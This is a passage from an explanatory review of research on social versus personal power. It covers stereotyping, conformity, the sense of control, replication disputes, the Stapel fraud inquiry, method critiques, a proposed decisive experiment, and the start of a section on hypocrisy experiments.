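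Cislak and colleagues thought their theory would be difficult to test in an experiment, because real positions of power come with both social power and personal control. That is true of real positions, but researchers can raise one without the other in a laboratory, at least for a few minutes, as Leach and colleagues tried to do with separate prompts for social and personal power. The recall task has its own weaknesses, but random assignment would at least rule out the kind of explanation illustrated by the man with the unpaid rent.

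Another problem is that Cislak and colleagues added the effects of social power and personal control together, when personal control may change the effect of social power. In experiments that Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen published in 2009, people with power became less aggressive after a boost to their self-esteem, which suggests that powerful people lash out when they feel inadequate. Cislak and colleagues themselves expect a boss in an insecure position to feel less in control and to have a greater need to assert his power. If so, personal control may have little effect on a clerk with no subordinates and a large effect on a boss with many, and a single average effect would be misleading for both.

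The questions about social power were also broad, asking how much influence people had but not what they thought it was for. Some people see power as an opportunity to get what they want, and others see it as a responsibility for those it affects. Overbeck and Park's participants felt responsible for their subordinates and learned a good deal about them. The surveys scored people with either view on the same scale, so the average effect of social power may combine a larger effect among some people with none among others.

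In *Power Increases the Self-Serving Bias*, Lammers and Burgmer (2018) tested whether power strengthens the self-serving bias, people's tendency to take credit for successes and blame others for failures, and whether personal control weakens it. They expected both effects, partly because of the results of Cislak and colleagues.

They asked 451 people to recall a group success or a group failure, say whether they or the others had contributed more to it, and rate their own sense of power and personal control. As expected, people who felt powerful showed a stronger bias, but personal control did not weaken it. Its estimated effect was close to zero (0.01, p = 0.86). People who felt little control gave themselves more responsibility for both successes and failures.

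In an unplanned analysis, Lammers and Burgmer found that power went with a stronger bias only among people with average or high personal control. If personal control kept the powerful honest, one would expect the opposite. Lammers and Burgmer suggest that people who feel little control dislike blaming others for a failure because doing so would mean admitting that others decide what happens to them.

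The result is a reason to doubt that personal control makes people behave better in general. It does not refute Cislak and colleagues, since claiming credit is much milder than exploiting people. Sense of power and personal control also correlated at 0.66 in this study, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### Why the theory conflicts with the stereotyping study

Cislak and colleagues did not measure stereotyping, but the predictions they made about it from their theory are almost the reverse of what Lammers, Stoker and Stapel reported.

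| | Lammers, Stoker and Stapel: social power / personal power | Cislak and colleagues: social power / personal control |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | lowers it / raises it | raises it / lowers it |
| Behavioural approach | raises it / raises it | raises it / lowers it |

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between personal power, which depends only on other people, and personal control, which also depends on things like luck, health and the weather.

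A fisherman who owns his boat and works alone has a great deal of personal power. If storms and falling fish stocks determine whether he can pay his bills, he may have very little personal control. A partner in a small law firm may be in the opposite position. She relies on the other partners for clients and needs their agreement to hire a secretary or take a long holiday, but she feels in control of her life because she chose the firm, likes the work and can see where her career is going.

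Lammers, Stoker and Stapel expected personal power to increase stereotyping because people who do not need others can ignore them. But Ric found that people who lose personal control also stereotype more, perhaps because sorting others into types makes the world seem more orderly. If both accounts are right, independence increases stereotyping and personal control reduces it.

Most people who are free of others probably also feel in control of their lives, because savings or a choice of employers gives them both freedom and a sense of control. If participants in the 2009 study also felt more in control when they remembered being free, the study may have underestimated how much freedom from others increases stereotyping.

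Cislak and colleagues expect social power to increase stereotyping only to the extent that stereotyping means treating people badly, which it doesn't always. For example, an overworked doctor may assume that an elderly patient is hard of hearing and speak to him loudly and kindly. A bully may know his victim well, including which remarks hurt her most. Social power could make a boss both more attentive to his staff as individuals and more willing to exploit them.

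## The view that both kinds rest on the same sense of control

Lammers, Stoker and Stapel blamed personal power for one kind of harm, and Cislak and colleagues blamed social power for others. Some psychologists give reasons to think the distinction matters less than either theory requires, because both kinds of power free a person from constraint. A boss can ignore most of her staff's opinions of her, just as a freelancer with savings can ignore most of his clients' opinions of him. If both feel in control as a result, and this feeling changes their behaviour, the kind of power they have makes little difference.

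### Rewards, freedom and threats

The theory behind much of this work comes from Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. It has three steps:

1. People with power get more rewards and have more freedom. People without it face more threats, punishment and social constraint.
2. Rewards and freedom activate behavioural approach, so people go after what they want. Threats and constraint activate inhibition, so people hold back and watch for trouble.
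3. Power therefore changes how people feel, what they notice, how they think and how they act.

| | More power | Less power |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Positive | Negative |
| Attention | Rewards | Threats, punishment, other people's interests, and whatever in oneself is relevant to other people's goals |
| Thinking | Automatic (quick and effortless) | Controlled (slow and deliberate) |
| Behaviour | Disinhibited | Inhibited |

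Keltner and colleagues define power as social power, but their explanation of its effects also relies on freedom, which is the core of personal power. Someone could therefore enter the approach state through the rewards of controlling others, freedom from others' control, or both.

The ruler whom nobody can remove has both rewards and freedom, and the indebted employee has little of either. The theory is less clear about the other two people. The closely supervised manager enjoys her staff's deference but has to fear her director, while the freelancer has nobody to fear but also nobody who defers to him. To predict which of them is more disinhibited, we would need to know how much each of rewards, freedom and threats matters. The theory therefore implies that the two kinds of power affect people in the same direction, but not necessarily to the same degree.

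Lammers, Stoker and Stapel agreed with part of this view, since they reported that both kinds of power raised behavioural approach. They disagreed with it about stereotyping. If power makes thinking automatic, and automatic thinking relies on group labels, both kinds of power should make people stereotype more.

In *From power to action* (2003), Galinsky and two colleagues added freedom to the definition of power, describing it as control over resources "without social interference". They found that people who felt powerful were more likely to act, whether in their own interest or the public's. In one experiment, participants who felt powerful were more likely to do something about a fan blowing in their faces. Moving a fan doesn't require control over anyone, only a willingness to act without waiting for permission.

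### How power weakens the pull of a situation

Social psychologists have found that situations influence people in many ways, for example through the opinions of those around them. In *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (2008), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues argued that power weakens this influence, so that people's own views and character determine more of what they do. They wrote that power is also "the capacity to be uninfluenced by others".

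One of their five experiments tested conformity in 45 undergraduates. Some did the recall task, writing about having power over someone or being under someone's power, and the rest did not write about power. The participants then did a deliberately tedious exercise, making a sentence from four of the five words in each of 20 sets.

Afterwards they rated how interesting and enjoyable the exercise was on a scale from 1 to 11. Most of them wrote their ratings on a sheet that ten earlier participants seemed to have filled in already. The researchers had invented these ratings, which averaged 9.75, and added comments such as "Fun, like a puzzle". One group got a blank sheet instead, to show what students thought of the exercise without seeing anyone else's opinion.

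| Group | Other people's ratings on the sheet? | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Did not write about power | No | 8.56 |
| Did not write about power | Yes | 9.59 |
| Wrote about being under someone's power | Yes | 9.55 |
| Wrote about having power over someone | Yes | 8.68 |

The false ratings raised students' own ratings by about a point, except among those who had recalled having power. These students rated the exercise about the same as people who had seen no ratings. Galinsky and colleagues also had another 25 students recall high or low power and then rate the exercise on a blank sheet. The two groups gave similar ratings (8.46 and 8.17), so feeling powerful did not by itself lower ratings.

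Recalling power reduced conformity compared with a neutral group that saw the false ratings. Recalling powerlessness did not increase conformity, but the neutral group was already so close to the false average that there was little room for an increase.

The other experiments had similar results. In one, 75 students drew a creature from another planet. Among those who recalled being under someone's power, 37 per cent drew wings if they had seen a drawing of a winged creature, and none did if they had not. Among those who recalled having power, the figures were 11 and 10 per cent. In another experiment, students who had completed word puzzles with answers like "boss" and "authority" invented product names that were less like the examples they had been given.

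These experiments were small. After Galinsky and colleagues removed three suspicious participants from the conformity experiment, the high-power group had eleven members and the low-power group nine. With groups that size, the chance of detecting a true difference of d = 0.8 is only about 40 per cent. Yet all five experiments gave statistically significant results, most of them not far below p = 0.05. If each experiment had a 50 per cent chance of a significant result, all five would be significant only about 3 per cent of the time. The true effects are therefore probably smaller than the published ones.

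The experiments also raised only social power. The high-power students recalled controlling someone else, thought about words like "boss", or expected to direct and reward a subordinate. Galinsky and colleagues found that these students were less open to other people's influence, which is how someone with personal power might behave. This is good evidence that social power can lead to the feeling that goes with personal power. But no group recalled being free without controlling anyone, so the experiments cannot show that freedom alone has the same effect.

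### Power and character

If the situation matters less to powerful people, their character should matter more. Galinsky and colleagues tested this with 72 students who were preparing to negotiate the purchase of a pharmaceutical plant. The students first made nine choices about dividing benefits between themselves and another person. Based on these choices, the researchers classified 35 students as mainly concerned with their own gains and 25 as mainly concerned with the joint result. They could not classify the other 12.

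Each student then read that the seller was either very competitive or very cooperative, and rated how much they would trust the seller and how much they cared about the relationship. Students in the neutral condition cared less about a relationship with a competitive seller (2.83 on a seven-point scale) than with a cooperative one (4.20). The seller's reputation made almost no difference to students who felt powerful, although they noticed it just as much. Their own values predicted their answers, and the self-interested students among them scored about 0.8 points lower than the others.

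The neutral group had only 19 members, too few to establish that values don't matter to people without power. Still, the result fits older work that Galinsky and colleagues cite. In 2001 experiments by Serena Chen and others, power made people who cared about others' needs more generous and people who thought in terms of fair exchange more self-serving. Sturm and Antonakis also connect the mixed effects of power with the freedom it gives people to express themselves.

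Galinsky and colleagues conclude that power is not inherently corrupting, because the pressures it removes can be good or bad. A hospital manager who stops caring what colleagues think may start to bully nurses, but she may also be the only person in a meeting to say that a popular surgeon's patients are dying too often. Galinsky and colleagues mention the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, which researchers have blamed partly on advisers' conformity.

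This view explains the conflicting evidence about power differently. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel would ask which kind of power a person has, while Galinsky and colleagues would ask what the person is like and what had been holding them back.

### Whether choice can take the place of power

If both kinds of power satisfy the same need, someone who has one should want the other less. Ena Inesi, Simona Botti and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Power and Choice* (2011). They treated power as control over other people and choice as the ability to select a preferred course of action. They proposed that both rest on a sense of personal control, and reported six experiments in support.

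*It's All About Control*, a press release from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, describes some of the experiments. In one, participants read a description of a boss or an employee, thought about how they would feel in that role, and then considered buying eyeglasses or ice cream from a shop with three options or one with fifteen. People who had imagined being the employee were more drawn to the larger shop and would drive further or wait longer to use it. In other experiments, people whom the researchers had deprived of choice expressed a stronger desire for a high-power position.

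Inesi and colleagues also predicted diminishing returns from having both power and choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with neither rate their satisfaction at 2 out of 10, and that either one alone raises it to 6. If power and choice met separate needs, people with both would be at 10. If they meet the same need, and one nearly satisfies it, people with both might be at only 6.5. The researchers found the second pattern. People were content with power, choice or both, and clearly dissatisfied only when they had neither.

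Inesi suggests that employers could use this. A junior employee who can choose his projects or how he does his work may feel better about his job, although he still has no authority over anyone.

Choice resembles personal power but is not quite the same. A prisoner whose canteen offers fifteen flavours of ice cream has more choice than one whose canteen offers three, but the guards control both equally. So the experiments do not directly show that freedom from other people can replace power over them.

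Social power and personal power may have different side effects even if both satisfy the same need. Bread and rice both relieve hunger, so someone who has just eaten rice wants less bread, but only bread harms a person with coeliac disease. Similarly, a manager's authority and a freelancer's independence could both satisfy the desire for control but lead the manager and the freelancer to treat other people differently.

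### Feeling in control of what one cannot control

Nathanael Fast and colleagues found that power can also make people overestimate their control. In *Illusory Control* (2009), they had people recall an experience of power or play the role of a manager or a subordinate. Those who recalled having power or played the manager felt more control over outcomes they could not affect. A shop manager, for example, might feel able to influence the national economy.

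Powerful people were more optimistic, had higher self-esteem and were readier to act, and this illusion of control statistically accounted for those effects. A further experiment ruled out good mood as the explanation. Fast and colleagues concluded that perceived control drives many of the effects that psychologists attribute to power.

An experiment by Galinsky and colleagues shows how such an illusion can work. Students had to record a speech in favour of a policy most students disliked, either building on part of a campus lagoon or abolishing the free week before exams. The experimenter told them which side to take, so they had very little choice. Students who had recalled having power still thought they had more choice than those who had recalled being under someone's power (3.43 against 1.95 on a nine-point scale).

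The high-power students also came to agree more with their own speeches. They rated their agreement at 4.90 out of 11, compared with 3.00 for the low-power students and 3.29 for students who had made no speech. People feel uncomfortable when they believe they freely said something they disagree with, and they can relieve this discomfort by changing their minds. The students who felt powerful had more reason to change their minds because they thought the speech was their own decision.

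So people can feel in control while others influence them. The students who felt freest were the ones whose opinions the experimenter changed. Galinsky and colleagues point out that a subordinate could use this by getting a boss to argue for a proposal that the boss believes is her own idea.

The data Leach and colleagues combined showed no sign that power over others makes people feel more in control of what happens to them. However, their participants rated how much control they had during the episode they had written about, whereas Fast and colleagues asked about outcomes outside it. Someone may remember a week of looking after younger cousins in which little went her way, and still feel more capable afterwards.

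### What people expect of the powerful

Ordinary people also seem to lump the two kinds of power together. *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* investigated why people think the powerful are immoral, in four studies with 2,744 participants in total. The researchers preregistered the studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction.

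In the first study, 397 people imagined either people who have power or people who lack it. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how typical it would be of these people to cheat, lie, behave immorally and serve their own interests. The average rating was 4.74 for the powerful and 3.61 for the powerless (d = 0.74). Participants also thought the powerful had much more of both social and personal power. The more of either kind they saw in the people they imagined, the more immoral behaviour they expected, and the researchers could not tell which kind mattered more.

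They therefore described the two kinds of power separately, using the four portraits of John. In the next study, 400 people each read one portrait and rated how likely John was to behave immorally:

| | John controls others | John does not control others |
|---|---|---|
| John is free of others' control | 3.60 | 3.51 |
| John is not free of others' control | 2.98 | 3.55 |

Three of the averages are nearly the same. Readers expected better behaviour only from the John with employees but little freedom, who corresponds to the closely supervised manager. The effect of one kind of power depended on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Controlling others made John seem slightly worse if he was free (by 0.09 points) and clearly better if he was not (by 0.57 points).

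This result would suggest that people trust those who have power over others as long as someone has power over them. But the researchers had not predicted it, and its p-value was 0.02. They looked for the same pattern among 964 people who read that John had underpaid his taxes, perhaps by mistake, but this time both kinds of power counted against him. Readers were more likely to think he had done it on purpose if he was independent of others (3.53 against 2.75) and if he controlled others (3.41 against 2.87). They also recommended harsher punishment in both cases.

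The last study, with 983 people, included the questions about immorality and the tax story. Each kind of power again made John seem more immoral. The effects were small to medium, equivalent to a d of about 0.29 for personal power and 0.39 for social power. The interaction in expected immorality did not reappear (p = 0.69), although a study of this size had about a 95 per cent chance of detecting one as large as the original. The original interaction may have been a fluke, or it may have come from the wording of the portraits, which the researchers had since changed.

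The result for personal power is less secure than that for social power. When readers answered the questions about immorality before the tax story, John's freedom had no effect on how immoral they expected him to be. Also, one of the four questions is about serving one's own interests, which is not always immoral and is what one would expect of a man who "can do whatever he wants". Because John always had either a lot or very little of each kind of power, we can't tell whether readers distrusted the powerful or gave the powerless extra credit.

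Most importantly, these studies measured beliefs about powerful people, not powerful people themselves. John is fictional, so readers' beliefs about him cannot be checked against his behavior. The beliefs still matter, because people may refuse to cooperate with those they distrust, or punish them more harshly. They could also be accurate. But people form their ideas of the powerful partly from politicians and tycoons, who usually have both social and personal power, so they have little chance to learn what each kind does separately.

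### When other people can lose

The evidence for a shared sense of control comes mostly from tasks in which nobody else had anything at stake. Participants drew creatures, rated a dull exercise, chose between shops or said how optimistic they felt. A supervised manager and a freelancer who both feel in control would plausibly draw equally original creatures, but that does not mean they would treat a vulnerable person equally well.

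The point is easier to see if we split the effect of each kind of power on some behaviour into two parts:

effect of social power = c + s

effect of personal power = c + p

Both kinds of power make people feel in control, and c is the effect of that feeling. Social power has a further effect, s, from things only it brings, such as having subordinates to exploit or look after. Personal power has a further effect, p, from things only it brings, such as not needing anyone's cooperation. For drawing aliens, s and p are probably close to zero, so the two kinds of power have about the same effect. For bullying, suppose that c is 0.1, s is 0.3 and p is −0.1. Social power then raises bullying by 0.4 and personal power has no effect on it, although both make people feel in control.

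There are good reasons to expect the difference between social and personal power to matter when other people can lose something. Suppose a boss and a freelancer are both in a bad temper and feel free to show it. If the freelancer shouts at a client, the client will hire someone else. If the boss shouts at an assistant who needs the job, the assistant cannot easily leave. This difference remains even if feeling in control made both equally willing to shout. The boss may also feel responsible for the assistant, as Overbeck and Park's participants did for the people under them, and this could make her kinder than the freelancer.

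Personal power may also matter by removing the threat of punishment. Someone who feels in control may still behave well because her director reads the complaints about her. If so, people who have both kinds of power are the most dangerous, since they have others to exploit and nobody to stop them. Adding c, s and p together would then underestimate the harm they do.

In surveys by Cislak and colleagues, social power and personal control had opposite associations, which would not have happened if a shared sense of control were all that mattered. Experiments on hypocrisy and selfish choices test the shared-control view more directly than those questionnaires, because they give people the chance to be strict with others or take more than a fair share.

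## Whether the difference in stereotyping has held up

The claim that social power reduces stereotyping and personal power increases it began with an experiment on 113 students and a field study. In 2019 Mayiwar and Lai published a replication of the experiment with 295 people, and two of the original researchers replied in the same journal. As of August 2026, this was the only replication listed for the original paper, *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, in the online replication atlas of FORRT, a group that promotes open research. The atlas recorded the outcome as "mixed". Nobody appears to have repeated the field study.

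### What the replication found

Participants again recalled a time when they had influence over others, a time when they were free of others' influence, or a neutral event. They then read a short story about a woman and rated how closely she matched the stereotype of a woman. Those who recalled social power stereotyped her less than those who recalled personal power, as the theory predicts. But neither group differed significantly from the neutral group, and the effects were considerably smaller than in 2009. Neither kind of power raised behavioural approach.

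We can roughly estimate the size of the effects from which differences were significant. If the three groups were equal, each had about 98 members, and a difference between two of them would need a d of about 0.28 to be significant. The two power groups differed significantly, so the gap between them was at least 0.28. Neither differed significantly from the neutral group, so each was less than 0.28 away from it. The neutral group must have scored between the other two, because otherwise one of them would have been at least 0.28 away from it. The gap between social and personal power was therefore between 0.28 and 0.56, which is small to medium. If we drew one person at random from each power group, the one who had recalled being free would give the more stereotyped answer between 58 and 65 times in 100.

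The original experiment had about 38 people in a group, so it could only have detected a d of about 0.46 or more. Lai counts six groups in that experiment, not three. If she is right and some comparisons involved only 19 people on each side, those could only have detected a d of about 0.66 or more.

The replication supports the claim that the two kinds of power have different effects. But neither group differed clearly from the neutral one, so we can't tell from it whether freedom makes people stereotype more than they otherwise would.

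### The reply from the original side

Lammers and Stoker (2019), in *Social and Personal Power*, disagreed with Mayiwar and Lai's conclusions, arguing that the replication largely supports the 2009 paper and giving reasons for the weaker results.

Their explanation for stereotyping is that the measure was unreliable. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, with the rest being noise. Noise makes an effect look smaller:

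observed d = true d × √reliability

The argument is sound, though limited. With a reliability of 0.5, a true effect of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.35. By the same calculation, the replication's gap of 0.28 to 0.56 would correspond to a true gap of 0.40 to 0.79.

However, Lai describes the two studies as measuring stereotyping in the same way. If the measure was as noisy in 2009 as in the replication, it should have shrunk the original effects too, which makes it more likely that chance exaggerated them. Lammers and Stoker would need to show that the measure was less noisy in 2009. Correcting for the noise also doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it scales up the confidence interval along with the estimate.

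Lammers and Stoker also correctly point out that the data are consistent with medium-sized effects. If the gap was 0.28, the confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.56, and if it was 0.56, the interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.85. Both intervals include a medium effect of 0.5, but if the gap was 0.28, a negligible effect is just as compatible with the data.

A test that the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed in 2015 is more favourable to the original finding. It checks whether the replication's estimate is clearly smaller than an effect that the original study would have had only a one-in-three chance of detecting. For groups of 38, that effect is a d of about 0.35. A gap of 0.28 or more is not clearly smaller than 0.35, so by this test the replication does not refute the claim that the two kinds of power affect stereotyping differently.

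The argument about behavioural approach is weaker. Lammers and Stoker count it as a success that social and personal power produced similar levels of approach, but the 2009 claim was that both kinds of power raise approach. Levels would also be similar if neither kind raised it, so similarity alone does not replicate the 2009 finding.

Lammers and Stoker attribute the missing effect to a change in the instructions. The objection is fair, since wording can matter and Mayiwar and Lai's study was meant to be a direct replication. But Lammers and Stoker offered this explanation after seeing the results. Researchers could easily test it by giving half of a new sample the 2009 instructions and the other half the 2019 ones. Even if Lammers and Stoker are right, the effect would be narrower than it first seemed, because it would depend on instructions that people with freedom at work or at home don't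 receive.

### Impressions of the rich and the poor

Lai, who had worked on the replication, suspected that a single score for stereotyping hides something. Research on impressions of social groups finds that people judge others mainly on warmth (whether their intentions are friendly) and competence (whether they can achieve their goals). Stereotypes often rate a group high on one and low on the other. For example, they portray the poor as warm but not very competent, and the rich as competent but not very warm.

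Lai recruited 377 people through Facebook and LinkedIn and asked them to rate their own social and personal power. She then randomly assigned them to give their impression of either poor or rich people. Besides warmth and competence, she analysed a separate dimension she called agency, which included working hard and keeping one's finances in order.

The participants held the expected stereotypes. On a seven-point scale, they rated the poor as warmer than the rich (4.81 versus 3.90) but less competent (4.01 versus 4.66) and less agentic (4.01 versus 5.18).

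Lai mainly wanted to know whether these gaps were wider among people with more power. The table gives the standardised coefficients, signed so that a positive number means people with more of that kind of power followed the stereotype more closely.

| Judgement | Social power | Personal power |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Competence | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Agency | +0.12 | +0.03 |

The top row fits what Lammers, Stoker and Stapel would expect. People with more personal power saw a wider gap in warmth between rich and poor, and people with more social power saw a narrower one, though Lai treats the latter result as too fragile to count. In the next row, contrary to what they would expect, more social power went with more stereotyping. People with high social power rated the rich about 1.1 points more competent than the poor, while people with low social power rated them only about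 0.2 points higher. (Lai's text attaches these figures to the wrong groups, but her table and conclusion agree on the direction.) This link between social power and the competence gap was the strongest of the six.

Lai concludes only that the two kinds of power are related to different judgements, and says that her results cannot easily show which of them promotes more stereotyping. That seems right, because if social power goes with one stereotype and personal power with another, the answer depends on the stereotype. The 2009 experiment used one woman in one story, so it could not have detected this.

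Lai called the study an experiment, but she randomised only which group people rated. Participants reported their own power, so the study cannot show whether the power or the belief came first. She measured social power with the Personal Sense of Power Scale, which doesn't measure either kind of power well, and her items for personal power also measured personal control. Lai considers one alternative explanation, that powerful people judge the rich kindly because they see them as part of their own group. She thinks this is less likely in Norway, where incomes are fairly equal and most people see both rich and poor as outsiders.

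Participants also described their impression of a group, which shows what they believe about the group but not whether they would judge an individual by it. A landlord may think poor people are disorganised and still read each applicant's references carefully.

### Diederik Stapel's part

Stapel was the third author of the 2009 paper and the second author of Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010), *Power Increases Hypocrisy*. In August 2011 three young researchers at Tilburg University reported that his data looked false, and the university soon suspended him. Tilburg and his two former universities each set up a committee to examine his publications. Willem Levelt's committee at Tilburg covered 2007 to 2011, Ed Noort's at Groningen covered 2000 to 2006, and Pieter Drenth's at Amsterdam covered the earlier years.

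The committees published their joint final report in November 2012. They had examined 137 publications, according to a letter Levelt wrote to *The Psychologist* a few months later. They found that 55 papers were fraudulent and that there was serious evidence of fraud in another 10. They also found at least some fraudulent data in 10 dissertations that Stapel had supervised. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) dates the 55 fraudulent papers to his years at Groningen and Tilburg, when he worked with Lammers.

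Whether a paper is suspect depends largely on who handled the data. Callaway explained in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* (2011) that Stapel often designed an experiment with a colleague or student and then offered to collect the data through contacts at other institutions. A few weeks later he produced a data file he had made up, and the colleague wrote the paper in good faith. The fabricated data had large effects and few missing answers, and rarely contradicted the hypothesis.

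Lammers told Callaway that he had worked independently of Stapel and had collected all the data for his doctorate himself. The committees' interim report, *Interim-rapportage inzake door prof. dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (2011), supports him. Noort's committee listed Lammers's dissertation among six about which it had no reservations. It wrote that in these cases either Stapel was the supervisor only for formal reasons or the student had controlled all the data from beginning to end. The student's control of the data matters because the committee strongly suspected that at Groningen Stapel also altered or added to data that others had actually collected.

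The clearance applies to the dissertation, so it would cover the two papers only as far as their experiments were part of it. Lammers made a broader claim on his staff page, according to Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011), a report in Tilburg's university magazine. He wrote that he had gathered or personally overseen all the data in the articles listed there. He was unsure about one article, which he had left off the page. The magazine compared the page with Stapel's publications and concluded that the missing article was probably a 2010 paper on power, behavioural approach and income, by the same three authors as the 2009 paper.

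Levelt's committee did find fraud in a different paper by Lammers and Stapel, a 2011 article on racist bias in legal decisions, for which Stapel claimed to have collected data from judges. The magazine had not picked out this article, so its comparison can miss fraud, and the committee's findings are stronger evidence. The committee did not include the 2009 paper or the hypocrisy paper among those in which it established fraud. The committees investigating Stapel also found no sign that any co-author had known what he was doing.

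*Psychological Science*, which published both papers, appears to have retracted neither. In May 2026 its page for *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* still showed the abstract without a retraction notice. This is some evidence in the papers' favor, because journals did not always wait for proof of fraud before retracting Stapel's work. One journal withdrew a 2002 article because fraud was "most likely" in the data he had supplied, according to a notice reprinted in Retraction Watch's *Retraction 46 arrives for Diederik Stapel* (2013).

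So there is no good reason to think that anyone invented the data on social and personal power. A reader who is still suspicious can set aside the 2009 experiment and rely on Mayiwar and Lai, who had no connection with Stapel's data and still found a difference in the same direction. That reader would lose the field study, which has no independent substitute.

### Doubts about the method

Both experiments used the recall task, and their results would be in doubt if it did not reliably make people feel powerful. The task is a form of priming, which means bringing an idea to mind to influence what someone does next. Other researchers have tried and failed to reproduce several well-known priming effects.

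People draw conclusions from how easily a memory comes, which complicates the recall task. Someone who immediately thinks of three occasions when she was in charge may feel powerful. Someone who follows the same instructions but takes five minutes to find a single weak example may decide that she has hardly ever had any power. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, found that this ease changes the effects of the task, and discussed it as a reason why some studies might fail to replicate.

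How hard it is to recall a memory could affect the comparison between the two kinds of power. Most students can probably recall a time when they felt free of other people, such as a first holiday without their parents, but they may find it harder to recall controlling someone. If so, the groups differ in how easy the task was as well as in the kind of power they remembered, and researchers can't tell which difference changed the answers unless they measure both. They should also decide in advance how difficult is too difficult, because otherwise anyone can explain away a failed replication by supposing that its participants had trouble remembering.

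People may also dislike the task. Rinderknecht (2019), in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power*, reports that recall tasks about power are widely unpopular among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs and many psychologists recruit participants. An annoyed worker may write carelessly, which would weaken any effect of the memory. The result could also be biased if people find one prompt more irritating or upsetting than the other.

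The studies were also small. In 2012, for example, Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported that power improved people's performance at golf (d = 0.71) and darts (d = 0.73). The confidence interval for golf ran from 0.03 to 1.38, so the true effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

The choice of comparison groups raises a different problem. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviews how psychologists have studied people with little power and which control conditions they have used. Its framework allows for curvilinear effects, in which the effect of extra power depends on how much a person already has.

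Suppose, with invented numbers, that people completely under someone's control score 5 on stereotyping because they are anxious and rely on quick judgements. People with moderate freedom score 3, and people who answer to nobody score 5 because they don't care. Studies could then get different results, each correct for the people studied, depending on which groups they compared. A study comparing only the least free and most free groups would find that freedom has no effect. One comparing the middle group with the most free would find that freedom increases stereotyping, and one comparing the least free group with the middle would find that freedom reduces it.

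The 2009 experiment compared high personal power with a neutral memory, so it belongs to the second type at best. Ric's finding that people who lose personal control stereotype more looks like the third type. Personal power is not the same thing as personal control, but even if it were, both results could be true because they are of different types.

### A study that could settle the matter

The four positions from the start of the psychology, those of the ruler, the supervised manager, the freelancer and the indebted employee, would make a better experiment than any of the existing ones. The three views each predict that a different one of them will stereotype most:

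| View | Stereotypes most | Stereotypes least |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from others causes stereotyping | Freelancer | Supervised manager |
| Power over others does harm, personal control does good | Supervised manager | Freelancer |
| Both kinds work through the same sense of control | Ruler | Indebted employee |

The first two views make opposite predictions about the manager and the freelancer, so comparing only those two would be informative. The prediction in the middle row assumes that the freelancer also feels in control of his life, and that stereotyping is a way of treating people badly. The researchers would have to check the first assumption with a questionnaire, and could avoid relying on the second by using a stereotype that does real harm, such as one that makes someone lose a job.

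Researchers should assign these positions for real, within the limits of a laboratory. Each participant might spend an hour running a small task with two workers. Half of the participants would decide how much the workers earn, and the other half would have no say. Independently, half would answer to a supervisor who can overrule them and cut their pay, and the other half to nobody. A fifth group would do the task alone, without any mention of power, as a baseline. To detect a nonlinear effect, the researchers could add a supervisor who can cut only a small part of a participant's pay.

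Participants would judge several people from different social groups, rather than one woman in one story. Each person's file would include some facts that fit the stereotype and some that don't, and the study would measure how far participants' judgements followed the group label when the facts didn't fit the stereotype. Some of the people judged should be the participants' own workers and others strangers. If power over others makes people attentive only to those whose work they depend on, the effect should appear for the workers but not the strangers. If power puts people in a general frame of mind, the effect should appear for both.

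The sample would have to be much larger than before. Five groups, each large enough to detect a true difference of 0.2, would need about 2,000 people in total if the outcome measure had no noise, and about 4,000 if its reliability were 0.5. It would therefore make sense to test the stereotyping measure first and drop it if it performs badly.

Researchers would also need to agree on how to measure power. Körner, Overbeck and Schütz (2025), in *Structuring Hierarchy Concepts*, reviewed questionnaires on power, status, dominance and prestige and criticized researchers for using different scales for the same thing. If a study used only one scale for social power, critics could object that it had measured something else. Researchers should measure control over others, freedom from others, personal control and responsibility separately, and check that the assigned positions changed the intended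 ones.

Finally, supporters of the competing views should design the study together and publish the plan before collecting data. Lammers and Stoker could approve the instructions and the measure, and sceptics could set the sample size and decide what result counts as a failure. If the two sides had done this in 2019, they would not have had to argue afterwards about whether the wording had changed or whether the measure was good enough.

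## Whether the two kinds differ in hypocrisy and self-interest

Psychologists also report that power makes people hypocritical and selfish. They didn't try to separate social from personal power in their experiments, so we have to work out from the methods which kind each experiment gave people.

Hypocrisy here means judging others more strictly than oneself, or holding them to standards one doesn't follow. A manager who pads her expenses and lets her staff do the same is dishonest but not a hypocrite. She becomes a hypocrite if she disciplines a clerk for padding expenses.

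### Five experiments on hypocrisy

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky ran the five experiments in *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, all with Dutch students. The committees that investigated Stapel's fraud did not list the paper as fraudulent.

In the opening experiment, 61 students did the recall task. Half then rolled two ten-sided dice alone in a cubicle to decide how many tickets, from 0 to 99, they would get in a lottery with prizes of up to €100. Nobody checked the dice. Honest students would average about 50 tickets, so a clearly higher average would mean some of the group had cheated. The other half rated how acceptable it is to claim too much for travel expenses.

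Students who had recalled power claimed more tickets than students who had recalled powerlessness (p = 0.04). They were also stricter about expenses, though not to a statistically significant degree (p = 0.08). The ticket result could easily be luck, because each group had only about 15 students, and two groups of that size who rolled honestly would differ by more than 20 tickets about one time in 20.

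Lottery tickets and travel expenses are also too different to compare directly, so the researchers could not measure the size of the double standard. In each of the next three experiments, they therefore asked about a single act. Some students rated how acceptable it would be to do it themselves, and others how acceptable it would be for someone else to do it, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable).

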